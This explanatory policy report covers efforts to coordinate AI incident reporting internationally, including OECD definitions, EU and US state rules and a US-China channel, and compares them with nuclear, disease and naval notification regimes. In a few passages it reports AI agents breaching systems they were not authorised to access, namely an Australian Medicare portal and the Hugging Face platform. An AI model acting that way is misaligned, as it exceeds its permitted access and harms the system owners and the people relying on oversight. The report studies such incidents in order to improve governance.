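# Current efforts toward internationally coordinated AI incident reporting

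## What AI incident reporting is and the main views on coordinating it

AI incident reporting is the practice of telling an authority when an artificial intelligence system has caused harm or come close to causing it. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had such reporting for decades, but it is newer in AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting requirements for general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can be used for almost any task. California has since added its own requirement, and those of New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

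These rules mostly govern what a company reports to a domestic authority. The problem of international coordination is whether that authority then tells other governments, and whether they would understand its account in the same way.

### The basic terms

The terms used in AI incident reporting are not settled, so a hypothetical case helps to define them. A Canadian company sells hospitals an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to prepare medicine labels. The agent runs on servers in Ireland. Because of a flaw, it sometimes drops the decimal comma that Brazilian doctors write, so 1,5 milligrams becomes 15.

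The flaw is an AI hazard while it could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so. In São Paulo, the agent prints a label with ten times the prescribed dose, but a nurse notices before the patient takes it, so the event is a near miss. Two weeks later, on another ward, nobody notices, and the dose puts a patient in intensive care. This is an AI incident, because the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has led to harm. The company works out what went wrong and files a report with Brazil's health regulator. The regulator then sends a notification to warn the governments of Portugal and Mozambique, where hospitals use the same agent and write decimals the same way.

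The definitions of "incident" and "hazard" used here come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives them in full. An OECD hazard can be an event or a standing circumstance, so it includes the nurse's catch, which would commonly be called a "near miss". For Wei and Heim, a hazard is a condition inside the system, and a near miss is an incident because something did happen, and only luck or someone like the nurse prevented the harm. If a government asked companies for "all AI incidents", the nurse's catch would be reported under Wei and Heim's definitions but not under the OECD's.

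Legislators have added narrower terms. EU law requires reports of "serious incidents", and the three US states require reports of "critical safety incidents". Each term has its own list of harms, and many events that the OECD would class as incidents fall outside both lists.

### Reports and notifications

Wei and Heim define reporting as information that passes one way, from someone who knows about an incident to an institution responsible for overseeing AI. Where the law requires reporting, the authority can penalise a company that does not report.

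No state oversees another, so a government notifies its neighbour because it has agreed to, or because it hopes for the same courtesy later. Wei and Heim's category of "inter-governmental reporting" mostly covers a lower level of government informing a higher one, as when a US state informs the federal government or a country informs an international body. A warning between two national governments is closer to what they call "sharing", which can run in both directions between parties of equal standing. They use "disclosure" for releasing information to the public or to the people affected.

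A full report can wait for at least part of an investigation, but a notification is most useful early, even if it has little detail. Portuguese hospitals, for example, need to know immediately that they should check their decimal commas, and can learn later why the agent dropped them.

### How a harm crosses borders

In the hospital case, no single country has all the information. The company in Canada has the agent's design and test records, the data centre in Ireland has the logs of what the agent did that night, and the hospital in São Paulo has the patient. Brazil's regulator can order the hospital to open its files but has much less power over a company in Canada. Canadian officials have that power but may never hear about the patient, and Canadian law would not require the company to tell them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers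 twenty jurisdictions and lists Canada among the eight that have no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI.

Every hospital that bought the agent has the same flaw at the same time, but each country may see only one odd event and think little of it. Someone has to compare the reports to spot the pattern. None of the reporting duties in the *Mapping* survey requires anyone to combine reports from different providers or compare them across models. The EU comes closest, but it still receives information one provider at a time.

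An AI agent can also cross a border by itself, over the internet. In 2026, an agent belonging to the US developer OpenAI breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then emailed an inbox meant for the general public. They add that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. The US government therefore could not be sure of learning about the breach, or be relied on to warn Australia.

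Closing these gaps does not require a single global law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, points out that countries can keep different rules as long as someone attends to what those rules miss when AI is developed, deployed and used in different places.

Only some failures call for an international warning. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria for identifying them, including whether containing the harm requires other countries' help and whether a near miss has exposed a failure that systems elsewhere share. When they applied the criteria to ten cases, they found that five needed international coordination, two warranted a lighter alert and three needed no international response. One of those three was an alleged plot involving the poison ricin, which many governments would presumably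 want to know about, so the criteria are not definitive.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim studied nine American industries where failures can kill or do serious damage, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They used these industries to identify seven choices that the designer of any reporting system has to make.

| Choice | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | NASA collects aviation workers' reports for learning; it does not regulate airlines |
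| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies, governments | The US aviation regulator has at least eight programmes for different workers, such as pilots and dispatchers |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | The EU AI Act puts safety and rights harms under one duty |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or actual harm | Platforms remove an AI-made political deepfake before it spreads: a near miss |
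| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | US law obliges makers of medical devices to report malfunctions |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes identifying details from aviation reports |
| What follows a report | Sharing, publication, investigation or penalties | The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents but cannot regulate airlines |

The design choices for a reporting system constrain one another. A system meant for learning depends on candour, and people are more candid when those receiving their reports cannot punish them, whereas a system meant for accountability needs the power to punish. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals, and they suggest that a government that wants both may have to build two separate systems.

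They are also wary of copying aviation. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975, and people who write about AI often cite it as the model. But when the US railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, only 23 of 800 railway companies took part. Participation could easily be as low in AI, because developers compete hard, guard their technical details, and have almost no labour unions like those that help run some aviation programmes.

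Some evidence supports mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's 2023 finding that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average. But the wording of such requirements matters. Where a state exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report them even when the thief had also taken the encryption key.

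Of 30 articles on AI incident reporting that Wei and Heim coded, only three addressed all seven choices. Eighteen did not specify whether reporting would be compulsory, and 13 did not specify who would file the reports, who would receive them, or both. The framework is less useful for international coordination because its cases are American and it includes little about exchanges between governments of equal standing.

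### The main views on where to begin

The OECD and the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, begin with common definitions and voluntary disclosure. Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a reporting format before setting up their schemes, because aligning the schemes later would be costly and inefficient. The G7's Hiroshima Process has a voluntary reporting framework, which the OECD says is meant to make developers' measures against risk visible and comparable.

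Cybersecurity reporting in the United States supports the OECD's argument fairly well. According to Wei and Heim, 22 federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other, and the data are hard to combine as a result.

The European Union and three US states have first required developers to report incidents, leaving the work of aligning their rules for later. In the EU, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for such models. California requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to report critical safety incidents, and New York and Illinois are about to do the same.

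Some states have aligned their rules anyway by imitating others. Fischer and Presta note that New York and Illinois use essentially California's definition, although they allow 72 hours for a report, while California normally allows 15 days. The differences between the states and the EU are larger.

The United States and China have turned to direct warnings between governments. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of working together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments are presumably more worried that one could mistake the other's runaway AI agent for an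 attack than they are about harms such as mislabelled medicine.

Technical institutes are another possible route for such warnings. Several governments have AI safety institutes that test advanced models, and their engineers could discuss a failure with each other without involving national leaders. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the closest US equivalent, a set of voluntary practices from October 2026. These practices give developers channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the national standards institute, NIST, and two security agencies. The channels lead to American agencies, so sharing the lessons with institutes abroad would take a further step.

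Governments can combine these approaches. Perset and colleagues designed the OECD format for both voluntary and compulsory schemes, and intend it to supplement national rules. In the hospital case, a legal duty would require the company to report the facts to a regulator, a shared format would let officials in Lisbon understand the regulator's account without guesswork, and a standing channel would get it to them the same night. The duty probably matters most of the three, because governments have little to share if companies tell them nothing.

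### The questions that divide them

Views differ on what should trigger a report. The OECD's definitions cover hazards as well as harm, while the laws mostly require a report only after severe harm has occurred. According to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), California officials concluded that a 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold. The brief recommends making near misses reportable. The US proposal to China covered incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). The case of the poisoned patient in São Paulo would probably not qualify. Wei and Heim worry that a low threshold can overwhelm an authority with reports of little use.

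The choice of recipient matters because people can use the same report for different purposes. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and when the engineers knew, is just as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company will write a different report for a regulator that can fine it than for a technical body that cannot. It will probably be even more guarded in what it publishes under a voluntary scheme.

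Views also differ on who should investigate incidents. The developer has the logs and the expertise, but also an interest in a mild conclusion. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation, and it recommends one for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The OECD framework standardises how events are described but gives no guidance on corrective action, so it leaves the choice of investigator to each country.

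A company can fully meet its legal duty by informing one authority, even if governments in other countries never hear of the incident. The channel between Washington and Beijing addresses this gap for those two governments, but it does not include others, such as Brazil, Portugal and Mozambique.

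## How nuclear, health and naval incident notification works

States already warn each other about nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and dangerous encounters at sea. They set up each system after something had gone badly wrong.

| | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks | Naval encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Convention on Early Notification, 1986 | International Health Regulations, 2005 | US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 |
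| What prompted it | Chernobyl | SARS | Collisions between warships |
| Trigger | A release that could matter to another state's safety | Two yes answers to four questions | A collision, damage or other incident between the two sides |
| Clock | "Forthwith" | 48 hours to assess, then 24 to notify | No deadline after an incident; three to five days' warning of dangerous activities |
| Who tells whom | The state with the accident tells affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency | A national focal point tells the World Health Organization | Each navy tells the other's attaché |
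| What follows | Updates and consultations | Verification, advice, sometimes a declared emergency | An annual review |

### Nuclear accidents

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn other countries. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, where staff at first suspected a leak at their own plant. Swedish officials worked out that the radioactive material had come from the Soviet Union and asked the Soviet government about it. That evening, the Soviet government announced the accident in a statement a few sentences long. Governments downwind had by then lost more than two days in which they could have told people to keep children indoors and cattle off the grass.

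Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The treaty text, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), requires a state to notify when three conditions hold. The accident must involve a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a fuel plant, a waste store or a shipment of nuclear fuel. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must also have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

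The Convention does not define "significance" by a dose or quantity of radiation. The state that had the accident makes the judgement, when it still knows little about what happened and has reason to be embarrassed. Because the Convention uses the words "likely" and "could", the state has some reason to notify early, before anyone has measured radiation abroad. But a reactor core can melt without creating a duty to notify other states, as long as the containment building holds. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radioactivity, so it would probably not have required notification.

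The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers submarine reactors, under the phrase "any nuclear reactor wherever located", and radioactive power sources in spacecraft, but not nuclear weapons. A state whose bomber crashes with a bomb on board therefore has no duty under the convention to notify anyone. Article 3 permits states to give notice of other kinds of accidents but does not require it. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all declared that they would give notice of accidents with nuclear weapons, but the decision in each case remained theirs.

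The Convention sets no deadline in hours, but the state must send a first message "forthwith" giving the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location. It must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear energy, and can notify countries that may be affected either directly or through the agency. It must then "promptly" send a longer message with the cause and likely course of the accident, the make-up and height of the release, the weather, monitoring results, and any protective measures taken or planned. Forecasters in neighbouring countries need the release height and the weather to work out where the plume will go. The state has to send only the information it has at the time, so missing data does not justify a delay. Afterwards, it must send updates and, as far as practicable, answer questions from affected states.

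Under the Convention, the IAEA mainly relays information. It passes the first warning on to all parties to the Convention, to its own member states and to any other states that may be affected, and gives details to any of them that ask. Each party names a contact point that is available at all times, and the agency keeps the list. The Convention gives the agency no power to inspect the accident site or to overrule a government that considers its accident insignificant. States can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state can opt out of these procedures when it joins.

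A country with no nuclear activities of its own can ask the agency to study how to set up a radiation monitoring system if it borders a nuclear state that has not joined the Convention. Such a system could help it detect an accident that its neighbour has no duty under the Convention to report.

Accidents that spread radiation across borders are rare, so the Convention has had few tests. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, Japan told the IAEA the same day that it had put the Fukushima Daiichi plant on heightened alert. Details came more slowly, and other governments complained that the agency was only repeating what Japan sent it. That September, the IAEA's members also tasked the agency with analysing such information and forecasting how an emergency might develop.

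Notification worked less well in 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel, and no state admitted to an accident. Scientists who pooled the readings traced the material to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses spent fuel at its Mayak plant. Russia denied that anything had gone wrong there. Even if there was an accident, Russia might not have had to notify anyone, because the concentrations in Europe were too low to be dangerous.

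### The severity scale and the operators' private exchange

The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to tell the public how serious an event is. It runs from 0, for events with no safety significance, to 7, the level of Chernobyl and Fukushima. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it.

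Officials rate an event on three counts: harm to people and the environment, loss of control over radioactive material inside the plant, and damage to the layers of backup that protect against an accident. The highest of the three is the event's rating. Because damaged backups count, a near miss can score as high as 3. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid had eaten a cavity most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The event was rated 3 even though nothing had escaped.

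Under the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), each country rates its own events and shares the ratings voluntarily. The scale is also a poor early warning. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at 4, then raised it to 5 a week after the tsunami and to 7 only on 12 April 2011, after most of the radioactive material had escaped.

Plant operators share lessons from smaller failures through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which they founded in Moscow in 1989 in response to Chernobyl. A plant sends WANO an account of what went wrong, and WANO circulates it to the other members but not to the public. Teams of engineers from other plants also visit each station and give its managers their findings in confidence. The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency run a similar restricted exchange for national regulators.

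Operators can be frank in a confidential reporting system because their reports will not be made public. Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the system works, and no one who learns of a failure elsewhere is obliged to act on it. In December 1999, a storm flooded the Blayais plant in south-western France and disabled some of its safety equipment. The industry had known about that flood for eleven years when the 2011 tsunami flooded the low-lying emergency generators at Fukushima.

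### Disease outbreaks

SARS, a severe respiratory disease that killed nearly 800 people worldwide, first appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. China reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2003. The international rules of the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty to report it sooner. Later that month, an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the disease to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

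States responded with a thorough rewrite, WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), which took effect in 2007. It replaced the three named diseases with a test that can cover almost any threat to health, including an unidentified illness. The regulations bind every WHO member that does not opt out, as Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States* (2026) explains. Each state names a focal point that must be reachable at all times.

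Four diseases skip the test, and a state must notify WHO of even a single case: smallpox, polio from the wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. For other events that might be of international concern, officials work through the four questions in Annex 2:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
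4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

The state has to notify if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. Yes answers to the first two are enough, so the state does not have to show that the disease will spread abroad.

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic shows how the test works. On 31 December 2019, the health commission of the Chinese city of Wuhan posted a notice about 27 patients with pneumonia. Seven were in a serious condition, so the answer to the first question was yes. Doctors did not know the cause, so the answer to the second was also yes. An official could have disputed the third, because the notice reported no clear evidence that the disease passed between people. The fourth was also open to dispute, although SARS had led to travel restrictions. Neither dispute would have changed the result, because the test requires only two yes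 answers.

Annex 1 of the International Health Regulations gives states 48 hours to assess reports of urgent events. Article 6, as reproduced by the Council of the European Union, then gives them 24 hours to notify WHO through the focal point and describe any health measures they have taken, for a total of at most 72 hours. The 24 hours begin only when the assessment ends, which is a weakness because a government that is slow to reach a conclusion has nothing to notify.

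WHO's (2023) compilation of proposed amendments shows that India, the United States and New Zealand tried to tighten the 48-hour limit by moving it into Article 6 itself and counting it from when the focal point receives the information. Russia and Malaysia proposed nearly the same change, but the limit stayed in Annex 1, among the capacities that states are to build.

National procedures add their own steps. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the focal point seeks sign-off from the health ministry before it notifies WHO of a disease on the always-notify list. The 24 hours start when the case is confirmed. If doctors strongly suspect such a disease but have no laboratory result, the focal point "may" discuss it with WHO. For anything else, the focal point and government disease experts make an initial judgement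 of the likely international impact.

After the first notification, the state must keep sending WHO what it learns, including laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and whatever affects the spread of the disease. WHO passes the information to other governments, in confidence at first. Its Director-General can then consult a committee of experts and declare a "public health emergency of international concern", which comes with non-binding recommendations on matters such as travel.

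Article 9 allows WHO to use unofficial sources, such as news reports, doctors' mailing lists and other governments, so it does not have to wait for the affected state to report an outbreak. Under Article 10, WHO can ask that state to verify what it has heard, and the state has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If the state refuses to cooperate and the risk is large enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries. According to WHO, more than 60% of first reports of outbreaks have come from unofficial sources, so WHO may still learn of an outbreak that a state tries to conceal.

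### How well states have notified outbreaks

States have sometimes notified quickly. In April 2009, US laboratories identified a new swine influenza virus in two children in California, and the United States notified WHO the day after it confirmed the second case.

The problem in the West African Ebola epidemic was late detection. The first victim, a small child in a Guinean village, probably fell ill in December 2013. Health workers mistook the disease for other illnesses common in the area, and Guinea notified WHO in March 2014, after a laboratory had found the virus. A reporting deadline could not have helped much before then. WHO did not declare an emergency until August, so prompt notification would not have guaranteed a prompt response either.

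COVID-19 is the harder case because the Regulations leave unclear when the 72 hours begin. A doctor in Wuhan alerted local officials to the unusual pneumonia on 27 December 2019. WHO learned of it on 31 December from the city's public notice and a mailing list for disease reports, not from China's focal point. It asked China for verification on 1 January, and China supplied details on 3 January. If the 72 hours began with the doctor's warning, they ended on 30 December, but if they began when officials in Beijing took up the matter, China was late by much less.

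Delays continued after the first message. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome several days before researchers made it public on 11 January, and WHO declared an emergency only on 30 January. An independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO's members concluded in 2021 that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory disease.

The Regulations also leave governments with a reason not to report outbreaks. In November 2021, South African scientists found the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and their government promptly reported it to WHO. Within days, dozens of countries had banned travellers from southern Africa, against WHO's advice. The Regulations provide no compensation for countries harmed by such bans and no penalty for late notification.

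The latest amendments do little about either problem. WHO (2024) sent states the revised text in September 2024, and it took effect for most of them a year later. It adds a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and requires each state to have a national authority that coordinates its work under the Regulations. Annex 2 now lists clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause among the events to assess with the four questions, so officials would have less room to decide that the test did not apply to an outbreak like the one in Wuhan. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and is not bound by them.

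### Encounters between navies

As the Soviet navy grew during the 1960s, its ships began to meet American ships all over the world. Soviet crews aimed weapons at US carrier groups, dazzled them with searchlights and cut across their path, while American jets flew low over Soviet ships. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who led the US Navy in the early 1970s, called this an "extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken", according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996).

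On 10 and 11 May 1967, two Soviet destroyers collided with the USS Walker in the Sea of Japan. The damage was minor (Griffiths, 2010, *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*), but Gerald Ford, then a leader of the opposition in Congress, suggested that American captains might be allowed to shoot. The head of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, replied that it was easy to imagine what would follow if warships opened fire whenever they collided. The United States proposed talks in 1968. A month later, a Soviet bomber making passes near the carrier USS Essex crashed into the sea, killing the bomber's crew, but Moscow did not accept the proposal until November 1970. The two sides signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

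Unlike the nuclear and health agreements, this naval agreement is mainly about preventing incidents. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) describes its rules of conduct. Ships must keep well clear of one another and must not hinder the other side's formations, or ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A ship spying on another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers, or shine lights on the other side's bridge, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships.

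The agreement also commits the navies to using shared signals to show what a ship is about to do. Ships must signal before they begin launching or landing aircraft, and must warn nearby vessels when exercising with submarines. The parties broadcast warnings of activities dangerous to ships or aircraft, normally three to five days ahead.

The Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances between the two sides' forces. The US Navy refused, partly because such limits would have hampered its intelligence gathering and partly because they might have set a precedent for the law of the sea. The agreement left the matter to captains' judgement and a committee, and Russian officials were still raising it in 2016, as an article from the U.S. Naval Institute recounts.

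After a collision or other incident, the US Navy gives its account directly to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and the Soviet navy gives its own to the American attaché in Moscow. The agreement calls only for "appropriate information" and sets no form or deadline. Within the US Navy, commands have 15 days to report a violation, according to the U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022).

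### The annual naval review

Senior officers from both navies meet once a year to review incidents. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes the first review, held in Washington in May 1973. The American leader, Vice Admiral Weinel, told his delegation not to posture or fish for secrets, and to accept that the Russians could be right. The airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, and Weinel's counterpart, Admiral Alekseyev, demanded to know where it was. For reasons he never understood, Weinel falsely answered that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was. The review led to a protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships.

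Later reviews dealt with recurring behavior as well as single events. US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment began to look like a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) also quotes Lehman on a Soviet complaint about how American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers, which led the US Navy to change its procedures.

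The meetings continued even when US-Soviet relations were very bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and that Moscow might treat a postponement as a breach. The American delegation went to Moscow but declined invitations to the more extravagant parties.

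In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, and the Soviet navy then harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's channel, and the harassment stopped. At the 1984 review, the Soviet officers discussed their conduct openly.

The agreement could not prevent an incident that a government wanted. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that had entered Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage. Both sides were following orders from the top. But the captains could talk to each other during the encounter, and Griffiths credits this with keeping it safe. The admirals discussed the incident at the review four months later, and their recommendations led to a political settlement in 1989.

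Poor relations have since weakened the system. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the reviews have lapsed for several years at a time, and the U.S. Navy held none in 2020 because of COVID-19. Russian attack aircraft made several low passes over American destroyers in 2016 and 2017, one of them within 200 yards of the USS Porter.

### What the naval figures can show about cause

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement taking effect. Pedrozo takes the figures from an article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and does not say what counted as an incident. Other accounts also describe a decline. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, though he was not a neutral judge.

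The agreement may not have caused the 60% fall. Relations were improving anyway, and the two governments signed their first big nuclear arms control agreements at the same summit. The Soviet navy might also have reined in its captains without a treaty. In 1971, a Soviet officer told an American negotiator that his service had put young, inexperienced captains in charge of its new missile ships and was worried about what they might do.

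The count also depends on how often the ships meet and how carefully crews report, so a low number can result from poor reporting as well as good behaviour. *Cold War at sea*, a dissertation on the confrontation, describes several benign years after 1972, before changes in American strategy brought the fleets into closer contact. In its 2022 message, the US Navy complained that its own commands were under-reporting incidents with Russia, and noted that an encounter they had judged safe could still break the rules.

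Warmer relations alone do not explain the fall in incidents well. Relations soured in the 1980s and the fleets met more often, but *Cold War at sea* reports that behaviour stayed correct and professional, with small exceptions. The current international collision regulations cannot explain the early fall either, because they took effect only in 1977. Individual complaints are better evidence of the agreement's effect than incident totals. When a practice stops after one side names it at a review, or harassment ends after a protest through the agreed channel, the link to the agreement is fairly direct. The agreement probably reduced incidents, but nobody can say by how much.

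The United States and China offer a rough comparison. In 1998 they agreed to hold consultations on safety at sea, but they did not adopt an agreement like the 1972 US-Soviet one. Three years later, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the American crew for eleven days. Griffiths finds that the consultation agreement did nothing to prevent or resolve the crisis. Pedrozo doubts that a copy of the US-Soviet agreement would have done better, because the two countries disagree about what the law of the sea allows off China's coast, and most of the harassment of American ships there came from civilian agencies and fishing boats, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover.

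## Common definitions and voluntary disclosure: the OECD and the Hiroshima Process

Countries cannot usefully pool incident reports if they define incidents differently. Suppose Brazil records every wrong dose that the hospital agent prints, while Portugal records only the doses that injure someone. Brazil's total will be much higher, even though both countries use the same software and their patients may be equally safe. An official in Lisbon reading a Brazilian report would also have to work out whether the "incident" put a patient in intensive care or only produced a label that a nurse threw away. The OECD wants to settle these definitions before each country builds its own database.

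Voluntary schemes can also start quickly. The G7 started the Hiroshima Process in May 2023, and the first company reports under it appeared in April 2025, without a treaty or a new law. States agreed on the nuclear convention only after Chernobyl, and on the current health regulations only after SARS. A company can take part in a voluntary scheme even if its government would never accept a binding duty. The OECD rewrote the Hiroshima questionnaire within sixteen months to cover AI agents, which would be very fast for a treaty amendment.

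### What counts as an incident

Under the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), an AI incident occurs when an AI system causes one of four kinds of harm, directly or indirectly, because of how people developed or used it or because it malfunctioned. The incident can be a single event, a series of events or a continuing circumstance, and can involve several AI systems. A serious AI incident involves the same four kinds of harm, with a higher threshold for each.

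| Kind of harm | AI incident | Serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Injury or harm to a person or group | Death, or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | Serious violation of the same rights or laws |
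| Property, communities, environment | Harm | Serious harm |

An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed what that community or society can handle with its own resources. A serious AI hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

These terms form a rough severity scale, like INES for nuclear events. Officials using INES rate an event on three separate criteria, but the OECD does not specify how much property damage counts as "serious". Death is the only clear threshold, so two careful officials could rate the same data breach differently.

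The definition of an incident is broad. It includes deliberate misuse. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a case in which fraudsters used AI-generated images and videos to pose as Brad Pitt and took €830,000 from a woman. The word "indirectly" broadens the definition further. The OECD's incident monitor lists Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs as an AI incident because the Australian airline is outsourcing the work as part of a programme that includes AI. The OECD's definition of an AI system also covers facial recognition, self-driving cars and social media recommendations, as well as chatbots and agents.

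Each government can decide which of these events it wants reported. This makes the definitions easier to accept but weakens the argument for them, since Brazil and Portugal could both adopt the OECD's terms and still collect reports of different events. They could still compare their serious incidents, as long as their officials used about the same threshold for "serious".

### The common reporting framework

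In March 2025, the OECD followed the definitions with a standard list of questions for incident reports. Perset and colleagues began with four existing resources: the OECD's system for classifying AI, its portal for product recalls, its incident monitor, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. They found 88 criteria in these resources, kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four, and added 19 that supplied missing information. The resulting 29 fields are in eight groups, and seven of the fields are mandatory.

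| Group | Fields | Mandatory | Examples of optional fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 9 | Title; description; how the AI system is related to the incident; who is reporting; supporting material | Date, country, name of the AI system, its developer or deployer |
| Harm | 4 | Severity; type of harm | Number of deaths or injuries, financial loss |
| People and planet | 3 | None | Who was affected, effects on human rights |
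| Economic context | 4 | None | Industry, link to critical infrastructure |
| Data and input | 1 | None | Link to the training data |
| AI model | 3 | None | Whether several AI systems interacted |
| Task and output | 2 | None | How much the system could do without a human |
| Other information | 3 | None | Action taken, steps to reproduce the incident |

The framework is intended mainly for governments and national authorities, but anyone can file a report. Submitters say whether they represent a government, work for the developer, use the system, or were harmed by the incident. Most of the other optional fields are tick-boxes or lists, so that officials can compare answers without reading every description.

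A report can be complete without the date, the country, the AI system or the company. This is sensible for a form open to the public, because a person who falls for a deepfake usually doesn't know which model produced it. According to TIME, more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. But those four facts matter a great deal in a warning between governments. Portuguese hospitals, for example, cannot check a product if the warning doesn't name it. Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more fields mandatory, so a regulator that takes reports from companies could easily require all four.

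The framework is currently better suited to classifying incidents than to finding their causes, and that would be harder to change. On the form, a submitter can tick a box to link the incident to the training data or the model, and then add a short explanation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that existing incident databases and reporting schemes, including the OECD's, do not systematically record what investigators need, such as an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). Developers hold these records and may consider them too sensitive for a voluntary database. Perset and colleagues accept that regulators may need further guidelines for people with privileged access, including questions about causes.

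### A real breach on the OECD's form

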